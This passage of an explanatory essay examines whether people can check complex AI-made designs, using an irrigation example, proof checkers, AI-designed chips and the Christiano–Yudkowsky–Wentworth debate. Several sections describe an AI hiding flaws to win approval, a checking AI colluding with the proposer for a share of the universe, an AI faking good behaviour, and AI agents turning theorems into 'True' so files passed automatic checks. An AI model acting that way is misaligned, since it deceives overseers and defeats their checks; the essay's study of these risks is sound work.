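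Later work has narrowed the claim. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs that, in specific cases, noise leads to many good models, but only a correlation between having many good models and having simple ones. Rudin now limits her claim to most problems with noisy outcomes and data in tables. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, which she calls non-noisy because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She also uses "simple" broadly, for models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. These can include curves that a purely linear formula can't represent, such as a risk that falls with age and then levels off.

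*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra time because she considers a flawed model more expensive than computing and analysts' time in high-stakes decisions. She also suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. An evaluator who asked an AI for the same comparison would learn whether it was giving up any accuracy by preferring readable designs, and how much.

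Rudin's argument and Christiano's support each other. Tests can show clearly whether a design works, even if nobody can read it, when outcomes contain little noise. If noise makes the results less clear, a readable design may do about as well as any other. Neither argument helps much with a design whose effects are predictable but take decades to appear, like Scott's second planting of spruce. Rudin's argument also concerns models that predict, while a canal schedule acts on the world. Design B's thousands of settings might be worth having because of how water moves through the canals, however noisy the harvests are.

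Readability can also improve accuracy. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from messy data, including trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted factors. The team could show this simpler model to the power company's engineers, whose comments helped the team find faults in the data and redefine the problem. On a fixed data set, the algorithms had differed by at most 1%, but Rudin reports that being able to interpret results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements.

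### A readable rule for Google's data centres

The AlphaEvolve scheduling rule, with its 0.7% gain, is an engineering example of the same view. A program called Borg assigns incoming jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processor is half idle, no further job fits, and the idle capacity goes to waste. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the whole rule that AlphaEvolve found to reduce this waste. If a job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

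−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, giving that machine a score of −3. On another machine, the job would take 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory, for a score of −5.25. Borg would favour the first machine, because the job would leave the second with plenty of memory but little processor capacity. A reader can also see that the formula fails for a job that requests no memory, since it divides by *m*, so an engineer knows to handle any such jobs separately.

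Novikov and colleagues tested the rule as well as reading it. They scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, tested the best one on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and measured the gain again after deployment. According to Google DeepMind, the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

The team chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have learned a scheduling policy by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues say the code performed better, and they call the practical advantages of readable code essential for a system this important. But they give no figures for the learned policy, and the rule has to balance only two quantities.

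Part of the safety came from Borg. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room for it. The same arrangement would limit the damage from an unreadable policy, and Google has used it for something close to one. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another scheduling method running on Borg, which feeds a model's predictions of how long each virtual machine will last into an existing scoring function. The method updates its predictions as a virtual machine keeps running, from 0.2 days at the start to a further 4 days once it has lasted a day, and uses them to correct earlier mistakes.

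### Repairing, adapting and contesting a design

Much of the case for readable designs concerns what happens after the evaluator approves one. Suppose a canal bank collapses in July. Under Design A, the water board can shorten the turns of the farms below the break and tell the farmers the same afternoon. Design B's schedule may now send more water down the canal than the canal can carry. The prices in the old certificate still give a valid ceiling on the harvest, because the condition *yA* ≥ *c* doesn't involve the canals' capacities, but the board can't work out from them which gates to close. It has to get a new schedule from the AI and check that one too.

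Readability also helps when people move a design to a new setting. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys different equipment. She argues that nobody using an interpretable model would have missed the problem. A test at the original hospital could easily miss it, because the word did help predict the diagnosis there.

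People affected by a decision have their own reasons to want a readable rule. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of entering each of COMPAS's 130 factors wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With a rule that uses only age, sex and prior offences, about 3% will, and a defendant can check all three entries. A judge can also see what a readable rule leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

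A person can contest a decision even if the whole design is long. Rudin gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan if any of many conditions holds, such as at least one recent missed payment combined with a high percentage of late accounts. There might be hundreds of conditions, but the lender has to show a rejected applicant only one that applied to her. She can then dispute the facts or argue that the condition is unfair.

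A lender could instead keep an unreadable model and use a second model to explain its decisions. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. She also says European data protection rules don't make clear whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model.

More recent work is more favorable to explanations. On the data sets in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box was somewhat more accurate than a readable model, and explanations derived from it lost little of what the readable model would have shown. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of real policy settings in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, so a rule's form doesn't guarantee that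 the people it affects will understand it.

These benefits come mostly from reading a design, whereas Christiano's argument covers every kind of checking. Someone who has tested a chip thoroughly may have good reason to buy it and still be unable to repair it. An evaluator who counts on being able to repair a design has to ask for a readable one, and may give up more than Christiano's argument suggests.

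### Designs without an agreed measure of success

Most of the evidence for this view comes from tasks where everyone can agree on a score. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it only handles problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator. Its later successes were also on problems a computer can score. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

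Writing down the score can be difficult even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months working out the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Those experts could at least recognise an invalid solution, whereas members of a water board may disagree about whether a plan has succeeded if it raises the harvest but drives twenty small farms out of business.

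Rudin's argument also depends on how models are scored, because the Rashomon set contains the models that come close to the best on some measure. D'Amour (2021) stresses in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models with equally good scores can process data in substantially different ways. Likewise, two water plans might produce harvests within 1% of each other but differ greatly in which families can keep farming. If the board has measured only the harvest, it can't conclude that the simpler plan is nearly as good overall.

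Christiano extends his claim beyond work that has a numerical score, to philosophy and forecasting. He thinks judging work in these fields is still easier than producing it, particularly if the work comes with a convincing justification. He acknowledges that these fields have less objective evidence and that other people's intuitions differ from his. Designing an institution is more like philosophy or forecasting than like scheduling jobs in a data centre.

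## The view that the best designs are beyond human checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks an evaluator who adopts only what people can check gives up almost all the value of a very capable AI. He expects the most valuable plans to depend on facts only the AI knows. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is nearly as pessimistic, but for a different reason that applies to refrigerators as well as AI.

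### Plans that rely on unknown facts

In item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list now hosted by his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky claims that if an AI's output could save the world, people could not check it before using it. The claim concerns what he calls a pivotal act, which means using a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take.

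Yudkowsky argues that if people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it now. An AI's plan for one must therefore use something the AI has worked out and people haven't, at least that this series of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, people can't predict everything the plan will do. The AI will also have searched through options they would never consider, and the plan will act on a world they only partly understand. Yudkowsky adds that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't be sure of foreseeing every effect of a plan even from a hostile human as clever as themselves.

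He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could inspect every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, and a simpler design wouldn't help, because the cooling depends on physical laws they don't know.

The argument is weakest where it infers that people can't judge a plan because they can't foresee all its effects. The water board can't foresee everything Design B will do, but the AI's certificate lets the board confirm that no other schedule would do better, given the table of crops. People in the thirteenth century could also have judged a working air conditioner by standing in front of it. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody gets a trial run of a pivotal act, because the first serious failure kills everyone. A certificate doesn't need a trial run, but it covers only properties that someone has written down, and nobody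 has a formula for whether a plan is safe for humanity.

Christiano thinks checking is much easier than designing in nearly every field, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he calls item 30 "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he doesn't think safety requires a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as progress in safety research or convincing demonstrations of the risk. He also expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects. If he is right, evaluators could check many modest designs, and item 30 would matter little even if it were true. This assumes that checking the parts is enough, which Wentworth gives some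 reason to doubt.

### Not knowing what to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues from the things in his house, such as his keyboard and refrigerator. He thinks that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. One such product, which he and Christiano have argued about at length, is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of it feels cold air and may never think to ask where the replacement air comes from.

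That question is easy to answer once someone has asked it, but knowing to ask it requires some of the expertise of an air conditioner designer. In such cases, checking a design requires much the same knowledge as producing it, so people who delegate because they lack that knowledge can't check the result either.

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, describes how his uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers. The app was a mess. A commenter objected that nobody needs to be a programmer to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't tell competent developers from incompetent ones, so noticing the faults didn't get him a good app. The same post quotes the essayist Paul Graham on what he calls the design paradox: a company without good taste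 can't make beautiful products by hiring a great designer, because it won't recognise one. An AI might have served the uncle better, since he could have sent the app back fifty times at little cost. That would have helped with obvious faults like slowness, but probably not with a security hole.

Wentworth doesn't think formal proof solves the problem. Suppose a contractor delivers a large C program, and the customer wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving this, but Wentworth says that stating what the customer wants in a form the tool accepts takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions. In another example, an AI gives Wentworth a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. The proof has to start from a description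 of those values, and he doesn't understand them well enough to tell a correct description from a wrong one. The water board has a similar problem if its table is wrong about the clay soil, but it can dig up some clay to check.

He also describes a project in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test as a whole before launch. If any part fails, the product fails. Even after a failed launch, a worker who built one connector may not know whether he did his job properly. Christiano's large projects would need very reliable parts for the same reason. If checking made each of the 100 parts 99% reliable and failures were independent, the product would work only 37% of the time.

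Commenters replied with examples of non-experts delegating successfully. John F. Kennedy couldn't have designed the rocket for Apollo 11, but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. One commenter suggested that a non-expert can commission a project if its success is easy to judge, the reward is large enough and credible, and capable people exist to do the work. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody then had a standard method for judging whether a treatment worked. Wentworth mostly agreed. He thinks that when people delegate successfully without such a clear result, they could often have done the work themselves, or were buying something standardised, such as a simple will. Experts may also notice when other experts do bad work, as doctors do.

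He sees Boeing's planes as "probably wildly suboptimal all over the place", though he accepts that they fly. He therefore reaches a milder conclusion than Yudkowsky's, that someone who delegates without expertise often gets a usable design that is much worse than the best one available. Christiano's defenders point out that checking can still be easier than designing even if every refrigerator has flaws that buyers miss.

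### Why familiar examples may mislead

Christiano's examples include software, chips and scientific papers. Wentworth objects that such examples are unrepresentative, because people mostly delegate work that they can judge. When outsiders can't judge a field's work, fewer of them buy it with confidence, and buyers are less likely to find out when it is bad. The cases of delegation that come to mind therefore mostly involve work that is easy to judge. For a fairer sample, Wentworth proposes picking household goods at random, but he hasn't published a count of how many turned out to be flawed.

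He also gives a mathematical case in which designing is easier than checking. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano answers that an evaluator who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Adopting only checkable designs in this way protects the evaluator, but it also means rejecting every useful program that stops for a reason the evaluator can't follow.

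AI systems may add to this bias towards easy cases. Wei expects AI to become much better at tasks that are easy to verify, because it can solve them much more easily. If so, an AI's successes in mathematics and code would be poor evidence of how well it designs pension systems. But this also weakens the case against checking, because an AI that stays weak at tasks nobody can score will produce few brilliant uncheckable designs, and we would lose less by refusing them.

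Designs can take a lot of work to check even in a field with good tests. Stanford's *Conclusions and Bigger Picture*, a set of slides on verifying computer hardware, reports that more than half the effort in chip projects goes into verification, and that in over 85% of hardware projects critical bugs still reach the first chips made. This fits with Christiano being more confident about judging finished chips than about judging plans for them. But he was comparing the work of judging a chip with the work of inventing it, while these figures measure how hard it is to find every critical bug.

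### A proposer that hides the flaw

A flaw is harder to find if an AI has hidden it to win approval or to serve an aim of its own. The AI needs only one place to hide the flaw, and that place could be anywhere, so the evaluator has to check the whole design.

Some people express this worry by counting plans. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible ten-page plans would convince the evaluator, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are good. A plan picked at random from the convincing ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being good, and selecting more strongly for convincingness doesn't improve the odds. The figures are invented, and no honest engineer picks plans at random. The same reasoning would imply that almost every convincing plan written by a human is bad. The argument does show that an evaluator who judges only by appearance depends on the proposer trying to produce a good plan, which a deceptive AI isn't doing.

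Christiano replies that evaluators can have another AI look for the flaw and explain it, since confirming a reported flaw is usually much easier than finding one. If they still doubt a report of a security hole, whoever found the hole can use it to break into the system. He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. He reports that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

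Christiano has asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise even after someone explains them. Wentworth answers that people would mostly miss such flaws even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggests looking for milder cases, in which a flaw takes an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Software is a good place to look, because an attack eventually shows whether a suspected flaw was real.

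The water board could use this method if Design B contained a setting that would flood the north canal in a wet April. A second AI could name the gate and the week, and a board member could add up the flows and compare the total with the canal's capacity. The method would work less well if Design B slowly drained the groundwater. The two AIs might offer rival models of the aquifer, and the board would need a hydrologist to choose between them. Wentworth cites juries, which hear lawyers attack each other's arguments and still have a reputation for unreliable verdicts. But that evidence is weak, because the verdicts may be unreliable for other reasons, such as courts explaining the law badly or jurors ignoring it.

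The board would also have to decide what to conclude if the second AI found nothing. If three AIs search independently and each has an 80% chance of finding a hidden flaw, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But three copies of the same model may miss the same flaws, so the second and third searches may add little. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike recommends a procedure that could help measure this, in which a researcher takes a real answer from an AI and changes it, usually by introducing a problem because that is easier than fixing one. The board could plant errors in old schedules and count how many the AIs found. But it would learn little about whether they can find flaws more subtle than the ones people know how to plant.

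The search also depends on the second AI's willingness to report what it finds. In one case on MIRI's list, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the designs of an AI that secretly wants to make staples. The staple-making AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. Yudkowsky says this deal requires a checker that can verify the commitment, which AIs at about human level can't do. Christiano's method might therefore work well with today's systems but fail with those that produce the most valuable designs.

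### Refusing such designs or accepting some unchecked

Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubt the checking rule for different reasons from Scott's. Scott's planners could have learned much of what they were missing from local people. Yudkowsky thinks no human has the missing knowledge, so leaving more decisions to local people wouldn't supply it. He also gives no reason to expect the rule to favour tidy plans, since a tidy plan could depend on an unknown law of physics. Wentworth's view is closer to Scott's, because an evaluator who doesn't know what to look for could often ask someone who does.

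People who accept that some valuable designs can't be checked can conclude that nobody should ask an AI for them yet. Wentworth wants people to learn the field first, because greater expertise lets them check more. When a commenter suggested getting an AI to help check plans, he compared this to a client who knows nothing about geometry hiring someone to verify an expert's plans for drawing lines. The client would do better to draw some lines herself. Learning the field takes time, which may be a disadvantage if rivals adopt the designs meanwhile.

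Yudkowsky would use an unchecked plan if he had good reason to trust the AI that wrote it. He says he would accept a pivotal AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks nobody can currently show that an AI is even that safe. He argues that researchers can't read an AI's intentions from its internal numbers, and that an AI that understands its situation can fake good behaviour.

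The other conclusion is to accept some designs unchecked and treat them as gambles. Commenters on Wentworth's posts argue that advice from an AI that might be misaligned can still be worth taking on average. Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance of successfully handing most alignment research to AI, though he doesn't expect such delegation to usually work. For the water board, whether to gamble depends mostly on the worst case. Suppose Design B adds 12% to the harvest if it is sound. If a bad version would destroy a fifth of one harvest, adopting the design is worthwhile on average as long as the chance that it is bad is below 37.5%. If a bad version would destroy a whole harvest, the limit is about 11%. If it would ruin the groundwater and lose fifty harvests, the limit is about 0.24%.

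The board would still need to estimate the chance that Design B is bad. If it can't check the design, it has to rely largely on the AI's record, and a deceptive AI could behave well on small, easily checked jobs until it got a more important one. Accepting unchecked designs is therefore easiest to defend when a failure would do little harm and the board would notice it in time to switch back.

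## Whether a design must be simple to be checked

Much of the worry drawn from Scott doesn't apply if evaluators can check complicated designs without reading them, by confirming a proof, measuring a finished product, or asking people how they fared in a trial. But for each of these checks, someone must first decide what the design should achieve, and that decision could reintroduce simplification.

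### Proofs that nobody reads

The certificate for Design B fits in a spreadsheet, but proofs about software can run to more than a hundred thousand lines, and people rely on them without reading them. They can do this because a program called a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. Checking this doesn't require understanding why the proof works, so the code that does it can be small enough for specialists to examine thoroughly. The proof can then come from anyone, even a careless person or a dishonest AI, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

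Suppose the water board wants to know that Design B will never overfill a canal, as long as no week is wetter than the wettest on record. The valley has 60 stretches of canal and the season lasts 30 weeks, so the AI does 1,800 sums, one for each stretch in each week. Each sum adds the water that the gates let in to the most that rain could add, and compares the total with what the stretch can hold. The checker goes through the sums, and the board reads the one-sentence claim, which would still be one sentence if the design were thirty times as complicated.

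Programmers have proved claims of this kind about large pieces of working software. One is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that all of its C code does what a formal specification requires, which, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. Another is CompCert, a compiler, which means a program that translates other programs from the language C into instructions for a processor. A fault in an ordinary compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert comes with a theorem that this doesn't happen. If it translates a program *p* into assembly code *a*, and *p* never does anything that C leaves undefined, then

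behaviours(*a*) ⊆ behaviours(*p*).

In words, the translated program does nothing observable that the original wasn't allowed to do.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a user still has to trust. The theorem doesn't cover parsing the C code or turning the assembly code into a file the computer can run. It also relies on formal definitions of C and assembly language matching what real programs and processors do. And it doesn't cover whether *p* was a sensible program to write, so if a programmer types the wrong gate number into the board's canal software, CompCert will carry that mistake into the compiled program.

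Not every part of CompCert needs a proof either. A processor has a small number of fast storage slots, and a compiler has to choose which values to keep in them, which is hard to do well. CompCert lets an unproven program choose, and a second program, which has been proven correct, checks the result each time. Someone could replace the first program with a much cleverer one that nobody understands, and users would be no less safe.

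### Running speed and proof effort

Measurements suggest that software loses only a modest amount of speed when programmers have to keep it simple enough to prove things about. Xavier Leroy, the lead developer of the verified compiler CompCert, reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 7% slower than with GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) found that seL4 performed about as well as other fast systems of its kind.

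Writing the proofs took far more work. The first proven version of CompCert took about three person-years, spread over five years, and came to 42,000 lines of Rocq, a language for formal proofs. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on proofs and proof tools for about 8,700 lines of C, or roughly 435 lines of code per person per year. At this rate, few evaluators would have asked for a proof.

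AI systems have started to reduce this effort. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to prove that one stage of another compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Human experts had taken several months to prove the same thing for a closely related stage. The assistant adapted their technique and wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the assistant and reviewed the proof but wrote none of it. The theorem covers only programs that finish running. The assistant also proved, with a counterexample, that the experts' technique for programs that run forever doesn't carry over.

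Wang and colleagues moved the proven core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, a newer proof language, in about six weeks. One expert directed many AI agents working in parallel, and the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction. In both projects the AI had a human proof to work from, so neither shows how quickly an AI could prove something about a design with no precedent.

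Wang and colleagues then gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to improve the Lean compiler. The AI added several new optimisations, such as duplicating parts of loops and reordering instructions, and the compiler still satisfied the correctness theorem. The AI could therefore make the compiler more intricate without anyone having to read the additions to know that the guarantee still held. Compared with the original CompCert, the improved compiler cut the running time of 29 small test programs by 11.7% and of ten standard benchmark inputs by 6.9%, though some of that difference existed before the AI started. A single trial can't show how reliably an AI would do this.

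Most of what AI systems produce has no such proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A proof checker would catch this kind of mistake in a formal version, because it would reject a step with the wrong sign. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mathematicians have to check those results by reading the proofs.

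Mint also reports doubts about whether the papers are clear enough for others to build on. A machine-checked proof doesn't help with that, because a reader may learn that a theorem is true without learning why. The water board could accept this, because it wants to know that the canals won't overflow and most of its members don't want to develop the theory further.

### Chips that nobody understands

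Nobody has proved anything about the wireless chips that an AI designed at Princeton University. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." His team described the method in Nature Communications in December 2024.

Wireless chips contain small metal structures that guide radio signals, such as antennas and signal splitters. Engineers usually build them from familiar shapes and then adjust the sizes. *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* (James, 2025) describes a different method, which uses AI. A neural network learns to predict how a metal structure of any shape will respond to radio waves, much faster than a physics simulation can. An optimisation program then starts from a random shape and keeps changing it until the predicted response matches the one the engineers asked for.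 This takes minutes, while the usual process can take weeks, and the resulting shapes look random.

The team manufactured some of the designs and measured them. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that they performed better than existing chips but gives no figures. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), gives figures for an amplifier with one of these arbitrary-looking structures at its output. At full power, the amplifier delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts across frequencies from 30 to 94 gigahertz. It converted 16% to 24.7% of the electrical power it drew into added signal power. An engineer can use measurements like these to decide whether to buy the amplifier without knowing why the metal is shaped as it is.

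Live Science reports that many of the AI's designs didn't work, and Sengupta says human designers still have to correct faults. For a chip, this is mostly a nuisance. If only one design in ten worked, an engineer would need about ten attempts to get a good one, and the failures would harm nobody. But an irrigation schedule for a valley can't be found by trial and error like this, because the failures would do too much harm.

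Chips are also unusually easy to measure. The metal structures' response to two signals together is the sum of their responses to each one alone. Engineers who have measured a structure at every frequency in a range can therefore calculate its response to any mixture of those frequencies. Farms don't work this way, because a crop that does well with extra water in either May or June may rot if it gets extra water in both months.

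The AI's chips departed less from normal practice than Sengupta's remark suggests. Live Science notes that conventional wireless chips are often so complex that nobody fully understands what happens inside them either. Buyers had long relied on measurement, but they knew what they wanted from a chip and could specify it in a few numbers.

### Asking the people who tried it

People who can't write down what they want from an institution may still be able to say whether they liked living under it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using an AI-designed rule for sharing money. Groups of four played an online investment game for real payment. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received an equal, smaller amount, though in some groups all four received 10. Each player chose how many coins to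 put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. A rule divided the fund among the players.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the other three each put in both of their coins, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The study compared the AI's rule with three existing ways of sharing, which would divide this fund as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
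|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares give everyone an incentive to hold back, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute. Proportional shares remove that incentive but keep the rich player rich. Under the last rule in the table, the rich player tended to contribute less when the others had few coins, and everyone lost some of the growth.

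The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like the people in earlier games. An AI then tested rules on these simulated players and learned to win their votes. The rule it found was close to the last one in the table, except that players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to keep. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against proportional shares and 54.5% against the fraction rule. Where wealth was most unequal, the AI's rule did no better than the fraction rule.

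It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won.

In a further experiment, a trial with real people exposed a flaw that simulation had missed. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who acted perfectly rationally to increase their own earnings. When starting wealth was unequal, this AI learned to neglect the rich player and pay the three others, which should have won three votes out of four. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. Overall, 57.2% of players preferred the rule from the AI that had learned from human behaviour.

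Nobody had explained the rules to the players, so they voted on what they had experienced, and in that sense they checked a design without reading it. The researchers could read it, though, because Koster and colleagues had deliberately prevented the AI from remembering earlier rounds so that its rule would fit on a two-dimensional chart. The study therefore shows that people can judge a rule by trying it, but not whether they could do so with a rule as complicated as Design B. The later experiments with a shared pool of resources go further, because people played under an AI planner that its makers found hard to explain, and the planner beat the hand-designed rules.

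A majority can also vote for a design that treats the minority badly, a risk Koster and colleagues acknowledge. If Design B moved water from 160 farms to the other 240, it might win 60% of the vote for that reason alone.

The games lasted ten rounds per rule, and the whole session took 20 to 30 minutes. A trial this short can favour a design for reasons that wouldn't hold in a longer one. In games where everyone started with the same number of coins, the AI paid more than a proportional share to people who gave generously. *Deep mechanism design*, a later article on this research, suggests that it did so to help players learn more quickly that giving pays off. Faster learning helps a rule win a vote after ten rounds, but after a hundred, players would probably have learned this under either rule.

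### Simple rules around a complicated interior

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed an arrangement in which people never try to judge the whole design. In his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, people make a few careful judgements, and AI systems then make a very large number of decisions that fit those judgements as well as possible. He prefers an open competition to putting a single AI in charge. Anyone can enter an AI, a human jury studies a random sample of the questions in depth, and the AIs whose answers come closest to the jury's gain the most influence over how the other questions are answered. In one application, dividing money among the open-source programs that Ethereum depends on, jurors carefully compare a few of the programs and the competing AIs fill in thousands of other comparisons.

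People need to understand only the competition and the sampled questions. The AIs can be as complicated as their makers like, and a bad one loses influence. Google's Borg similarly lets its scheduling rule choose only among machines that have room for the job.

A random sample is good at detecting common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose Design B has 12,000 settings, and a jury of farmers examines 300 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. The board can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the settings are bad. But if a single setting would flood the north canal, the jury had only a 2.5% chance of examining it. The board would still want a hard limit on canal levels, with a proof that the schedule respects it.

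Sampling also works only if people can judge each decision by itself. A juror can judge whether one program deserves more credit than another, but would find it much harder to judge whether gate 212 should open for forty minutes in the ninth week, because that depends on what all the other gates are doing. For Design B, people would have to judge results such as harvests and water levels, and set the outer rules in those terms.

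### Someone still has to read the specification

With all of these methods, people read the statement of what the design should do instead of the design itself. That statement can be wrong without anyone noticing. When the AI agents translated CompCert's theorems into Lean, they reduced 1,091 of them to the single word "True". The files passed the automatic checks because "True" is trivial to prove. If the project had gone straight on to the proofs, the checker would have accepted proofs that guaranteed nothing.

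Wang and colleagues found these errors by having other AI agents compare each translated statement with the original before much work went into proofs. A water board that asks for a new design has no original to compare its specification with, so its members have to decide for themselves whether the specification covers what they care about.

Suppose the board starts with the shortest specification it can think of, which is the largest harvest that the reservoir and twelve canals allow. The simplified model behind the certificate also limits how much water each field can use. A standard result shows that such problems always have at least one best schedule in which nearly every field gets either all the water it can use or none. At most thirteen fields, one for each limit on the reservoir and canals, get an amount in between. The usual solving method finds a schedule of this kind. A family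 whose fields yield slightly less than their neighbours' could get no water, and the AI would supply a valid certificate that no schedule produces more crop.

So the board adds a rule that every farm must get at least 70% of the water it would have had under Design A, the rota. The rule takes one sentence to write and adds 400 limits to the problem, and the certificate works as before. The certificate now also includes a number for each farm, showing how much the upper limit on the harvest falls for every extra unit of water the board guarantees that farm. Members can debate fairness knowing how each guarantee affects the possible harvest, which they could not do with the rota.

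The next rule is harder to write. Some farmers are worried about their wells, so the board wants to limit how far the groundwater may fall. To turn this limit into a condition that a checker can use, the board needs a model of how water moves underground, but its members have no way to choose between the models that two hydrologists offer. Then someone mentions that neighbours swap turns when a pump breaks down. Nobody has recorded these swaps, and Design B does not provide for them.

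The board could keep adding rules. Each might be easy to read, but the rules affect one another, and with 40 of them there are 780 pairs that might conflict. At some point the members will stop, probably once they have written the rules that are easy to state and agree on. Their specification is then a simplified description of the valley, much as the foresters' tables recorded timber and left out the soil. Design B can be extremely complicated and still meet that specification exactly.

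An omission can also do more damage under Design B than under the rota. The rota wastes water, and some of that water seeps from the canals into the groundwater and replenishes it. An AI told to maximise the harvest will put that water on the crops instead if its specification doesn't mention groundwater. Whoever drew up the rota may not have known about groundwater either, but they weren't trying to use all the water. So the more thoroughly an AI optimises a design, the more it matters what the specification leaves out.

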